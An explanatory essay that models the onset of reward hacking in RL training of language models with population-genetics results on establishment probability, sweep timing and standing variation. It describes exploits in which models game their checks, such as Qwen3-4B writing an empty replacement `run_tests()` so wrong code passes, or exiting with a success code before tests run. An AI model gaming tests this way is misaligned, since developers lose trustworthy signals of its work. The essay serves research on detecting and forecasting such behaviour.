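# Establishment Probability and Selective-Sweep Timing as Models of a First Exploit Rollout

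## What does a first exploit rollout have in common with a new mutation?

Population genetics is the mathematical study of how common each version of a gene is in a population and how that changes over generations. One of its oldest results is that chance usually eliminates a single new mutation within a few generations, even if it benefits its carrier, and that such a mutation only occasionally spreads to the whole population. A pattern that looks similar occurs when developers train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable. Early in training, a model may almost never produce a response that cheats the scoring, and a hundred steps later most of its responses may do so. The first cheating response to earn a reward resembles the new mutation because it is rare, it has an advantage, and whether it spreads depends partly on luck.

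### Training on automatically checked rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. The same prompt can therefore give different responses. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The policy is the resulting rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A rollout is one complete response that the training software draws from the policy and scores.

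In many current training runs, a program called a verifier scores each response by comparing it with a known solution or running its code against tests. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) describe these verifiers in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model trained this way, identifies the method's dependence on reliable reward signals as its weak point.

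*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one training step into four operations. First, the software samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, usually for several prompts at once, for a total of B rollouts. The verifier then scores each rollout. Next, the software computes each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than its group. Finally, the software updates the weights slightly to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

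The most common recipe for the advantage is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an additional value function to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and takes the average reward of the group as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \varepsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

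The formula gives rare successes a large advantage. If one rollout in a group of 16 earns a reward of 1 and the other 15 earn 0, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the lone success gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If eight of the 16 succeed, each success gets only +1. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) explicitly includes this last case in its simulation. A cheating response therefore gains most when the honest attempts in its group fail, and gains nothing when they all pass.

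### Reward hacking

Developers cannot write down everything they want from a response, so they reward a measurable stand-in. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as a shift in probability, during training, towards responses that score well on this stand-in but do worse at the real objective. It traces the problem to Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An exploit is one particular kind of response that earns reward without doing the intended task.

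*Steering RL Training* gives a simple example of an exploit, found by the small open model Qwen3-4B while it was being trained on medium and hard programming problems. Each prompt mentions that a function named `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but does not show the function. The researchers deliberately let a response replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. A wrong solution can then earn the reward for a correct answer if the response includes a `run_tests()` that does nothing. Some of the model's replacement functions consisted of little more than `return` or `pass`. Others printed the test values without checking them, or checked only the elementary examples in the problem statement. The researchers count a rollout as reward hacking only if its code passes the model's own tests and fails the real ones. They think the loophole is close to mistakes that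 developers could make, such as defining the tests in a block of code that runs before the model's code does.

The reward does not distinguish an exploit from an honest response. As Moya and colleagues point out, training maximizes the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and both kinds count equally towards it.

### A flat stretch and then a takeover

Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its responses. The runs in *Steering RL Training* used GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt and 256 per step, so at the starting rate such a response would appear about once every four or five steps. Yet hacking rollouts outnumbered correct ones after roughly 80 to 100 steps in every observed run with the loophole open and no countermeasure. When evaluated on prompts that gave the test function other names, the trained models hacked about 79% of the time.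 In another 14% of cases, they answered correctly but still wrote their own test function.

The shape of the curve is easier to see in an artificial case. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect added a hidden bonus for using the word "silver" to an ordinary writing task and trained a one-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. The share of responses containing "silver" stayed near zero at first, then rose to about one half within roughly 20 steps and later saturated. The 20 steps are no guide to other exploits, because a planted word is a much easier exploit than a fake test function: a response can contain the word and still do the task.

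During the flat stretch, it may be that no exploit rollout has yet earned a reward, or that those that did have left no lasting effect. The exploit may also already be compounding from a very small share. Suppose that the odds of an exploit start at one in a thousand and double every ten steps. The exploit share is then only 3% at step 50, but reaches about 20% at step 80 and one half at step 100. On a graph this looks like a sudden discovery, although the odds grew at a constant rate. A steep climb is therefore poor evidence about when, or whether, anything was "discovered". The main reason to borrow from population genetics is that it has separate tools for the waiting and for the growth.

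### Variants, selection and chance

Biologists call a version of a gene a variant (or allele), and its frequency is the fraction of all copies of the gene that are that version. A new variant arises by mutation, typically in a single copy. Selection tends to raise the frequency of a favoured variant because its carriers leave more offspring on average. Chance drift also changes frequencies at random, even when no variant has any advantage, because each generation descends from a finite and partly random set of parents. A variant that reaches a frequency of 100% has gone to fixation. For a variant with no advantage, the probability of fixation equals its present frequency, so one that makes up 20% of the copies has a 20% chance.

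A favoured variant does better than a neutral one, but its advantage gives little protection while only one copy exists. A carrier might leave 1.05 offspring on average where others leave one, with the actual number varying randomly around that average (a Poisson distribution in the textbook case). It then has a 35% chance of leaving none, compared with 37% without the advantage. Its few descendants, if any, face much the same risk in the next generation, and the variant's overall chance of survival, by a formula of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, is only about 10%.

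But once the variant has a few dozen copies, their lines are unlikely to all die out, and the variant counts as established. Its spread from there until nearly the whole population carries it is called a selective sweep.

### How far the likeness goes, and who has worked on it

An exploit corresponds to a genetic variant, and the exploit share, p, corresponds to the variant's frequency. A higher advantage corresponds to leaving more offspring. Random variation in which responses end up in a batch corresponds to genetic drift.

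The selection half of this comparison has a mathematical basis. Rad and colleagues, studying verifiers that make random errors, found that the average effect of GRPO updates follows a form of the replicator equation, which evolutionary theorists use for types that become more common when their fitness is above the population's average. Their equation predicts that wrong answers will take over once the verifier passes them more often than right ones. When they trained a model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, the reversal appeared at about the predicted point. Soubki and colleagues derived a version of the Price equation, which also comes from evolutionary theory. In their version, the change in the average level of a trait over one step equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step multiplies each response's probability, provided that a given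 response always keeps the same trait score. If the trait is "uses the exploit", its average level is p. For 15 internal features of a small model, the changes they estimated in this way correlated at 0.98 with the changes they measured. As they acknowledge, the equation accounts for a step after the fact and does not forecast the next one.

Moya and colleagues track the odds of hacked against correct responses, but deliberately remove sampling noise to keep the mathematics tractable. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) includes this noise in an equation based on the standard Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before. The random term shrinks with the square root of the batch size. That paper applies the equation to a different problem, how GRPO can lose variety among correct solutions until only a few remain. *The evolution of sex for artificial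 intelligence* (2026) also uses the Wright–Fisher model, applying it to successive AI models that learn from one another's output.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs and built a simulator that alternates between sampling behaviours and reinforcing them. They define the onset of hacking, t50, as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. They fitted the simulator's rules to earlier runs and did not use population genetics.

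No published work seems to combine these ideas to estimate the probability that a first exploit rollout leads to a takeover. An estimate that applies Haldane's formula to reward hacking is not yet an established result.

Such an estimate has to cover whether an exploit persists after earning its first reward or later updates push it back down, how many steps pass before one persists, and how fast it then spreads.

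Existing experiments show that whether and when an exploit takes hold can vary. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom used open models to repeat an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had linked reward hacking to wider misbehaviour. One of the exploits ends the program with a success code before the tests run. In one set of runs, Golechha and colleagues first trained four models on invented documents describing the exploits, then began reinforcement learning with prompts that didn't mention these exploits. Both Olmo models came to hack reliably, but neither GPT-OSS model did. This result alone does not show whether the exploit appeared and faded in the GPT-OSS runs or never appeared. Deng and colleagues also found that onset times differed when they repeated the same training recipe with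 identical settings.

The comparison has one large flaw. A genetic variant disappears when its last carrier dies without offspring, whereas a policy stores probabilities in its weights. The software discards each rollout after updating those weights, so a step that happens to contain no exploit does not set p to zero. Permanent loss can occur when developers train a new model only on a finite sample of an old one's text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows, for a simple model of such retraining, that any wording missing from the sample is lost for good.

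A mutation also creates a new variant, whereas a first exploit rollout is a sample of something the policy already had some probability of producing. For the fake test function, that probability was 0.09% or less. If it were exactly zero, the equations of Rad and colleagues imply that no amount of this training would raise it.

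## What are the odds and the timetable for one rare beneficial variant?

A new variant with a 5% advantage has a roughly 10% chance of surviving, according to a formula that Haldane published in 1927. Predicting when a population will change also requires knowing how long a lasting mutation takes to arrive and how long its descendants then take to spread.

This example uses a hypothetical population of N = 1,000,000 individuals with a mutation rate of U = 0.00000001 (one in a hundred million) per individual per generation. The selection coefficient is s = 0.05, so carriers leave 5% more offspring than others. The individuals are haploid, meaning that each has one copy of the gene, as bacteria do. Formulas for diploids, such as humans, often contain an extra factor of 2 because each individual has two copies.

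### Haldane's survival probability

The method goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. According to *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, he realized that one can study the carriers of a very rare mutation separately from the rest of the population. They are too few to compete with one another, so each carrier's family grows or dies out independently, in what mathematicians call a branching process. Haldane used the same method in the fifth part of *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*.

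Haldane assumed that a carrier's number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + s. The Wright–Fisher model gives nearly the same distribution. Each of the N members of the next generation draws its parent at random, so a given carrier has N chances to be chosen, each with a probability of about (1 + s)/N. When N is large, the carrier's number of offspring is close to Poisson.

Let q be the probability that the line descending from one carrier eventually dies out. If the carrier has k offspring, the line dies out only if all k of their families do, which has probability $q^k$. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

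$$q = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} e^{-(1+s)}\frac{(1+s)^k}{k!}\,q^k = e^{-(1+s)(1-q)}$$

Writing x = 1 − q for the survival probability turns this into

$$1 - x = e^{-(1+s)x}$$

The value x = 0 always solves this equation. When s is positive, the only other solution is the survival probability. When s is zero, there is no other solution, because a neutral line in an infinite population always dies out eventually.

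To get a simple approximation, take logarithms of both sides, expand ln(1 − x) as −x − x²/2 − x³/3 − …, and divide by −x:

$$1 + \frac{x}{2} + \frac{x^2}{3} + \dots = 1 + s$$

If x is small, the x² term hardly matters and x ≈ 2s, which is Haldane's result. Keeping that term gives x ≈ 2s − (8/3)s². Bürger (2026) uses this expansion in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* to judge the accuracy of various bounds.

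| Selection coefficient s | Survival probability from the full equation | Haldane's 2s | Error of 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0197 | 0.02 | 1% too high |
| 0.05 | 0.094 | 0.10 | 7% too high |
| 0.1 | 0.176 | 0.20 | 14% too high |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 1.00 | 72% too high |
| 1 | 0.797 | 2.00 | not a possible probability |

The approximation works well for advantages of a few per cent, the range Haldane had in mind. It fails for a variant that doubles its numbers every generation (s = 1), and adding the correction term doesn't help, since 2 − 8/3 is negative. For a large advantage one has to solve the full equation numerically, which shows that even a variant that doubles has a 20% chance of dying out.

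Applying the same equation one generation at a time gives the risk of loss over time. With s = 0.05, the 35% risk of loss in the first generation grows to 51% after two generations, 70% after five, 80% after ten and 86% after twenty, and it levels off at 90.6%. Most of the risk therefore comes at the start, and a line that survives 20 generations has about a two-in-three chance of lasting for good.

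### Offspring numbers that vary more or less

Two variants can have the same average number of offspring but very different chances of survival. Suppose nine carriers in ten leave no offspring and the tenth leaves ten or eleven, so the mean is still 1.05. A new variant that reproduces this way survives with a probability of only about 1%, compared with 9.4% in the Poisson case.

CSHL Press' *The Probability of Fixation of a Slightly Advantageous Allele*, a textbook supplement, shows why only the variance of the offspring number matters when s is small. The probability that all k families die out is $(1-x)^k$, which for small x is close to 1 − kx + k(k − 1)x²/2. Averaging over k gives

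$$1 - x \approx 1 - (1+s)x + \frac{v}{2}x^2$$

where v is the variance of the number of offspring. (The average of k(k − 1) is close to v when the mean is close to 1.) Solving for x gives

$$x \approx \frac{2s}{v}$$

A Poisson distribution with a mean near 1 also has a variance near 1, so the formula reduces to 2s. In the example where one carrier in ten does all the reproducing, v is about 10, so the survival probability falls to about a tenth of the Poisson value.

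The factor in front of s depends on how a population reproduces. In *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (2007), Desai and Fisher use a model in which individuals give birth and die at random moments. Offspring numbers have a variance of about 2, and the survival probability is close to s. They put the survival probability at about 2s for the Wright–Fisher model and closer to 2.8s for cells that divide in two, as in many laboratory experiments. For s = 0.05, these factors give survival probabilities of 5%, 10% and 14%. Desai and Fisher add that no single model is correct, since real populations probably match none of them well. In their 2008 review, Patwa and Wahl likewise stress that the survival probability is sensitive to how a mutation benefits its carrier.

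For nearly a century, researchers justified applying results from an infinite branching process to a finite population mainly by a plausible argument that by the time carriers are common enough to compete with one another, they are too numerous to die out by chance. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models*, proved the 2s/v formula for a broad class of models with a constant population size. Their proof applies as N grows large and s shrinks but stays well above 1/√N. For a population of a million, 1/√N is 0.001, so s = 0.05 is comfortably above it.

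### Kimura's formula for a finite population

Haldane's calculation gives the probability that a line never dies out in an infinite population. In a finite population, a variant can instead reach fixation, after which only a new mutation can replace it. *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* (2013) makes this distinction and points out that a weakly favoured variant's fixation probability can therefore differ from Haldane's result.

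Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, found a formula that starts from any frequency p. It treats the frequency as a quantity that changes continuously, with a steady push from selection and random jolts from chance drift. Let u(p) be the probability that a variant now at frequency p eventually reaches fixation. Over one generation the frequency changes by a small random amount with mean M and variance V. The probability of fixation today must equal the average of the probabilities that will apply after that change, which leads to

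$$M\,\frac{du}{dp} + \frac{V}{2}\,\frac{d^2u}{dp^2} = 0$$

In a haploid population with constant selection, M = sp(1 − p) and V = p(1 − p)/N. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, so the slope of u must fall in proportion to $e^{-2Nsp}$. Since u is 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1,

$$u(p) = \frac{1 - e^{-2Nsp}}{1 - e^{-2Ns}}$$

Kimura worked out this case for diploids, where the exponents contain 4N, as they do in *A Tutorial of the Poisson Random Field Model in Population Genetics*. Kimura noted that the method applies equally to haploids.

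As s approaches zero, u(p) approaches p, the chance that a neutral variant takes over. A single neutral copy in a population of a million therefore has a one-in-a-million chance. With s = 0.05, a single copy has a 9.5% chance, which is nearly the same as the 9.4% from the branching process and almost 100,000 times the neutral chance.

In a very small population, the same advantage has little effect. If N is 10, a single favoured copy has a 15% chance of fixation, compared with 10% for a neutral one. Selection determines the outcome for any variant that is no longer rare when the product Ns is much larger than 1, while drift dominates at every frequency when Ns is below 1.

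The effective population size, Ne, enters Kimura's formula through the variance V. If reproduction is very uneven, frequencies fluctuate as though the population were smaller than N, and V becomes p(1 − p)/Ne. The probability for a single copy is then about 2sNe/N. For a haploid population Ne is roughly N/v, so this is Haldane's 2s/v again. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* describes 2s as an upper limit that the probability almost never exceeds in a Wright–Fisher population of constant size. The probability can exceed 2s if the population keeps growing, because a typical individual then leaves more than one descendant and new lines die out less often.

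These results all assume that s is constant. Kimura also considered an advantage that varies at random from one generation to the next, with mean $\bar{s}$ and variance $V_s$. If $V_s$ is more than twice $\bar{s}$, even a variant that is already common in a very large population can disappear after a run of bad generations. In Kimura's example, where the mean is a tenth of the variance, a variant that starts at a frequency of 1% has about a 3% chance of taking over. With a constant advantage of 5% and a population of a million, a variant at 1% would have 10,000 copies and be practically certain to take over.

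### How many copies make a variant safe

Once several copies exist, the variant disappears only if all their lines die out. If each line has a survival probability of about 2s, the probability that n lines all fail is

$$(1-2s)^n \approx e^{-2sn}$$

With s = 0.05, a variant with ten copies still has a 37% chance of being lost. The chance falls to 14% at twenty copies, 2% at forty and 0.3% at sixty. Population geneticists usually consider a variant established at about 1/s copies, which is 20 here. Because the risk falls gradually, a more cautious definition could just as well require two or three times as many.

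Comparing selection with drift gives the same scale. Over 1/s generations, selection changes the number of copies, n, by an amount comparable to n itself. Drift adds a variance of about n per generation, or n/s over the same period, so its typical effect is √(n/s). The two effects are equal when n = 1/s. Drift matters more when there are fewer copies than that, and growth becomes steadily more predictable as n rises above 1/s.

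The threshold does not depend on population size, provided that N is much larger than 1/s. Twenty copies are enough whether the population is ten thousand or a billion. In the worked example, twenty copies are 0.002% of all individuals, so the variant's fate is largely settled long before an ordinary survey could find it.

Boenkost and colleagues divide their proof into similar stages. They show that the number of carriers climbs to somewhat above 1/s with a probability of about 2s/v. From there, the variant almost certainly spreads to a noticeable fraction of the population and then to fixation, so nearly all the uncertainty about its success is in the first stage.

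### The wait for a mutation that lasts

Each generation, N individuals mutate with probability U, so the mutation supply is NU new copies per generation. In the example this is 0.01, or one new copy every 100 generations. Each copy has a survival probability of about 2s, and the average wait for the arrival of one that will establish is therefore

$$T_{\text{wait}} \approx \frac{1}{NU \times 2s}$$

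With 2s = 0.10, the wait is 1,000 generations. The more accurate survival probability of 0.094 raises it to about 1,070. On average, between nine and ten mutations die out before one succeeds. Desai and Fisher write the wait as 1/(NUs) because a new mutation survives with probability s in their model.

The wait varies widely around this average, even among identical populations under the same selection. If the chance of success is the same small number every generation, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Half of these populations would have their successful mutation within about 740 generations. One in twenty would have it within 55, and another one in twenty would still lack it after 3,200.

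kr-colab's *Probabilities of fixation* notes that the rate at which neutral mutations reach fixation does not depend on population size, N. A larger population produces more of them, but each has a proportionally smaller chance of fixing, so the two effects cancel. In the haploid example, NU × 1/N is U, or one fixation every hundred million generations. The survival probability of a beneficial mutation does not shrink with N, so the wait for one is a tenth as long in a population ten times larger.

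The wait ends when the successful mutation first appears, as a single copy. The time this copy needs to multiply belongs to the sweep.

### The rise to one half

While a variant is rare, its copies multiply by about $e^{s}$ each generation. Growth slows as the variant becomes common, because more and more of its carriers compete with one another. The logistic equation describes both phases:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p(1-p)$$

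Dividing by p(1 − p) and integrating shows that the log-odds rise in a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \ln\frac{p(0)}{1-p(0)} + st$$

The variant starts as one copy, so p(0) = 1/N and its log-odds are about −ln N. At one half the log-odds are zero. The time from one copy to half the population is therefore

$$T_{1/2} \approx \frac{1}{s}\ln N$$

For N = 1,000,000, ln N is 13.8, and the rise takes about 276 generations. The curve is symmetrical, so going from one half to the point where a single copy of the old variant remains takes another 276 generations, for a total of about 553. (Strictly, a carrier average of 1.05 offspring gives a growth rate of ln 1.05, or 0.0488, which lengthens these times by 2 to 3%.)

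The variant is rare for much of this time. It takes about 184 generations to go from one copy to a frequency of 1%, then only 92 more to reach 50%. An observer who could not detect it below 1% would see nothing for the first two-thirds of the time it takes to reach 50%.

The sweep time depends on the logarithm of population size, so it is far less sensitive to N than the wait is. A tenfold increase in N adds (ln 10)/s generations to the rise, or 46 in the example, but doubling s halves the time.

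### Why survivors get a head start

The calculation of 276 generations wrongly assumes that the variant grows at its average rate from the first copy onwards. That average includes the lines that die out. Desai and Fisher show that a line that survives has usually grown much faster than average at the beginning, since a slow start would probably have ended it.

In the Wright–Fisher example, the average number of descendants per new mutation after 20 generations is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. By then 86% of the lines have died out, so the surviving 14% average about 19 copies each. Selection alone would take about 60 generations to turn one copy into 19.

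In the long run the surviving lines are larger than the overall average by a factor of one over the survival probability, or about 1/(2s). Their later growth therefore looks as though they had started with 1/(2s) copies, which is 10 in the example. Using this as the starting number in the logistic equation gives

$$T_{1/2} \approx \frac{1}{s}\ln(2Ns)$$

or about 230 generations. Desai and Fisher's own version is (1/s) ln(Ns), because the survival probability in their model is s instead of 2s. They warn that the literature sometimes gives (1/s) ln N, and that for s = 0.01 the mistake amounts to about 500 generations. By their account full fixation takes about twice as long as the rise to a large fraction of the population, or roughly 460 generations in the worked example.

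Chance in the early generations also makes the time a variant takes to rise vary, by an amount of order 1/s. Under Desai and Fisher's distribution, adjusted to the Wright–Fisher survival probability, about nine in ten surviving variants in the example would reach a frequency of one half between roughly 210 and 290 generations after the mutation. The waiting time varies much more, by thousands of generations.

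The next table shows how the timetable changes with population size and selection. The mutation rate is the same in every row, and the rise time is (1/s) ln(2Ns).

| Population size N | s | Survival probability | Average wait (generations) | Rise to one half (generations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2.0% | 5,070 | 990 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 9.4% | 1,070 | 230 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 17.6% | 570 | 122 |
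| 10,000,000 | 0.05 | 9.4% | 107 | 276 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.05 | 9.4% | 11 | 322 |

In a population of a million, the wait for the right mutation is several times longer than its rise, so the timing depends mostly on when that mutation happens to arrive. In a population of a hundred million, there is almost no wait and the rise takes nearly all the time, so the whole process is faster and more predictable.

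Desai and Fisher put the threshold between these two regimes at a mutation supply, NU, of about 1/ln(Ns). In the worked example, the threshold is 0.09, nine times the actual supply of 0.01. Above the threshold, new beneficial mutations establish before earlier ones finish spreading, so different mutations can compete.

The same mutation can also arise more than once during a sweep. With N = 10,000,000, a second copy destined to survive will usually appear before the first one's descendants make up half the population. In *Soft Sweeps III*, Pennings and Hermisson (2006) studied sweeps in which the favoured variant has several independent origins. They found that recurrent mutation at biologically realistic rates leaves a genetic pattern substantially different from that of a classical sweep from a single copy. When the supply of mutations is large, which copy survives no longer matters to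 the timetable.

### Copies already present when selection begins

The favoured variant is often already present at the start, unlike in the cases described so far. A mutation may have been neutral or slightly harmful until the environment changed, for instance when a hospital began using a new antibiotic. Biologists call the copies that exist at that moment standing variation.

Standing variation removes the wait for a new mutation and much of the risk of losing the variant by chance. If n copies are present when selection begins, the probability that at least one of their lines survives is about 1 − $e^{-2sn}$. With s = 0.05, that probability is 39% for five copies and 63% for ten. It is almost 100% for a hundred copies, which make up only 0.01% of a population of a million.

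The rise is also shorter. From a starting frequency p(0) that is small but represents many copies, the time to one half is

$$T_{1/2} \approx \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1}{p(0)}$$

A variant that starts with a hundred copies in a population of a million would make up half the population after about 184 generations. If the population started without any copies, this would take about 1,300 generations on average, with 1,070 of waiting and 230 of growth. With a hundred copies, the head start from surviving no longer applies, because failed and successful lines average out and the total grows at close to the expected rate from the beginning.

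The number of copies present when the variant becomes useful depends on its earlier effect. If it was slightly harmful, selection removed a fraction c of the copies each generation while mutation supplied NU new ones, giving an average of NU/c copies. With the example's supply of 0.01 and a c of 0.001, the average is 10, but because the supply is so low, the population has no copies most of the time and occasionally has many. With a supply of 10 and a c of 0.1, the average is 100, and some copies will nearly always be present.

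Qwen3-4B occasionally attempted the fake test function before training, so by this distinction the function looks more like standing variation than a variant that has yet to arise.

### Counting establishments in yeast

Ordinary sequencing cannot detect a few dozen cells among millions, so biologists cannot normally watch a mutation establish. Levy, Blundell and colleagues, in *Quantitative evolutionary dynamics using high-resolution lineage tracking* (2015), avoided this problem by labelling yeast cells with DNA barcodes, which are random sequences of 20 DNA letters inserted at one harmless location in the genome. This gave them about 500,000 distinguishable lineages, and they could track the size of each over time by sequencing only the barcodes.

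They split the labelled yeast into two cultures and let both evolve for about 168 generations with a limited supply of glucose. Every eight generations or so, they diluted the cells 250-fold into fresh medium, leaving about 70 million. Lineages without a beneficial mutation drifted up and down in size, then declined as fitter cells took over. When a lineage had an established mutation, it grew exponentially, and they calculated s from its growth rate.

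The researchers then extrapolated this growth back to the point where the mutant would have numbered about 1/s cells. This establishment time approximates when the mutation occurred, with an uncertainty of a few times 1/s because early luck can make a mutation look older or younger than it is. To check the values of s, they measured the fitness of 33 clones separately in direct competition. The two sets of estimates agreed well, with an R² of 0.81 after they excluded outliers.

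In the first culture, about 25,000 beneficial mutations with an advantage above 2% established before generation 112, spread over about 5% of the lineages. An earlier method that detected only mutations above 1% frequency would have found about 15 adaptive lineages.

Standing variation accounted for a good part of this. The two cultures grew together for about 48 generations before the researchers separated them, and about 6,000 of the mutations that arose in that period became established in both. Levy and colleagues consider such mutations normal in any large population grown from a single cell.

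Mutations with an advantage above 5% occurred about once per million cells per generation, so 70 million cells produced about 70 new ones each generation, compared with 0.01 in the worked example. If roughly one in ten survives, several establish every generation and there is almost no wait.

Levy and colleagues observed the successes but not the individual failures, so their experiment did not directly measure the survival probability of 2s. It does support a random early phase followed by steady exponential growth, and it gives the timing in detail.

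It does show that adaptation is more predictable when the supply of beneficial mutations is large. For about 80 generations, the average fitness of the two cultures rose along very similar curves, driven by many thousands of common mutations with advantages of 2 to 5%. By generation 112, about a hundred much rarer mutations with advantages above 10% were driving the increase. These had established at different times in the two cultures, and the curves had diverged.

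## What plays the part of mutation supply in training?

In training, the closest counterpart to the mutation supply, NU, is the expected number of exploit rollouts per step. This is Bp, where B is the number of rollouts per step and p is the probability that a rollout uses the exploit. The waiting times derived from this comparison are calculated, not measured in training runs.

### How often an exploit rollout appears

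The probability that all B rollouts miss the exploit is $(1-p)^B$, so the chance that a step contains at least one exploit rollout is

$$1-(1-p)^B$$

When Bp is well below 1, this probability is close to Bp, and the mean wait is about 1/(Bp) steps. The table uses a batch of 256 rollouts and assumes that p stays at its starting value, p0.

| Starting share p0 | Exploit rollouts per step | Mean wait (steps) | Chance of at least one in 200 steps |
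|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 0.23 | 4 to 5 | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 39 | 99.4% |
| 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 390 | 40% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00026 | 3,900 | 5% |

The first row is the rate at which Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack before training. As with mutations, the wait for a first exploit rollout varies a lot around the mean. At a p0 of 0.0001, half of all runs would have one within about 27 steps, but one in twenty would still not have one after 117 steps.

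The formula assumes p is the same for every prompt, but some exploits work on only a few. Suppose each step has 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, only one prompt in a thousand allows the exploit, and 10% of the rollouts on such a prompt use it. The average p is still 0.0001, but the mean wait roughly doubles to about 77 steps, because exploit rollouts now come about two at a time on average.

An exploit rollout also has to earn a reward before training can reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, include this condition in a quantity they call exposure. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with other language models as judges, some of which accepted worthless answers such as a lone "{". Exposure is Bp, the number of rollouts per step times the rate at which the model produces a given worthless answer, multiplied by the chance of a reward, which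 is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that answer.

In runs where they had first planted such answers by fine-tuning, the step at which hacking set in was almost inversely proportional to exposure, as a supply formula would predict. But by then the model had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the exploit, so the wait for a first exploit rollout can be a small part of the wait for visible hacking. Deng and colleagues likewise found that the starting rate alone does not determine the onset.

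### An exploit that is there before training

Because the policy can already produce the exploit before the first update, with probability p0, the exploit is closer to standing variation than to a new mutation. The difference from ordinary standing variation is that a policy can hold less than one copy. At a p0 of 0.0001, an average batch of 256 contains 0.026 exploit rollouts. A population has to have either no copies or at least one, and if it has none it must wait for a new mutation. A policy whose latest batch contained no exploit draws the next batch from nearly the same probabilities. (They are not exactly the same, because rewards for other responses also change the weights and can move p up or down.)

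A model that samples from its full range of tokens gives every possible response some probability, so p0 is never zero, although it may be too small to matter. The value of p0 also depends on sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens.

Bp corresponds to NU only at the start of training. NU counts new mutants but not the copies that carriers pass on to their offspring. Once rewards have raised p, many exploit rollouts are effectively descendants of earlier ones, and Bp counts them together with those that would have appeared anyway. The initial wait should therefore be calculated from B times p0.

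### Measuring a rate close to zero

Suppose a developer samples 1,024 responses before training and finds no exploits. A true exploit rate of 0.29% would still give this result 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only higher rates. At B = 256, a rate of 0.29% would produce an average of about 0.75 exploit rollouts per step.

Finding no exploits in n samples leaves an upper limit of about 3/n on the exploit rate. A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each draws 51,200 responses. If the developer tested that many samples beforehand and found no exploits, the result would still be compatible with an expected three exploit rollouts during the run. To bring the expected number below 0.05, the developer would need about three million samples without an exploit.

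Seeing a behavior once before training gives only a rough estimate of its rate. In another of its hidden-bonus experiments, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, and reports that 0.16% of the model's stories contained the word beforehand. The starting rates it lists for six such words are all multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company sampled 640 stories and only one contained "Tuesday". The true rate could then be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. With the company's batch size of 128, the mean wait for the first such story could be as short as one or two steps or as long as 200.

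Lyu and colleagues took a much larger sample from their model before planting any exploits. Of 174,760 responses, 19 (0.011%) were of the 14 kinds of worthless answer they were looking for, or 0.028 per step at their batch size of 256. In a 300-step run without planted exploits, they found five such answers among 76,800 responses, and no exploit took hold.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model produces a rare behaviour. Researchers draw responses from a second model that produces the behaviour more often, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used this method for harmful answers to harmful requests. The second model was the original with its internal activations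 altered to make it less likely to refuse. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

Other methods don't use a second model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift sampling towards unfinished responses that seem likely to produce the rare event. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a limited set of test queries to predict behaviour that never appeared in the test.

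### EleutherAI's reasoning interpolation

The AI research group EleutherAI applied importance sampling to reward hacking to test whether the method estimates the exploit rate accurately while exploits are still rare, and whether a rising estimate predicts later exploits.

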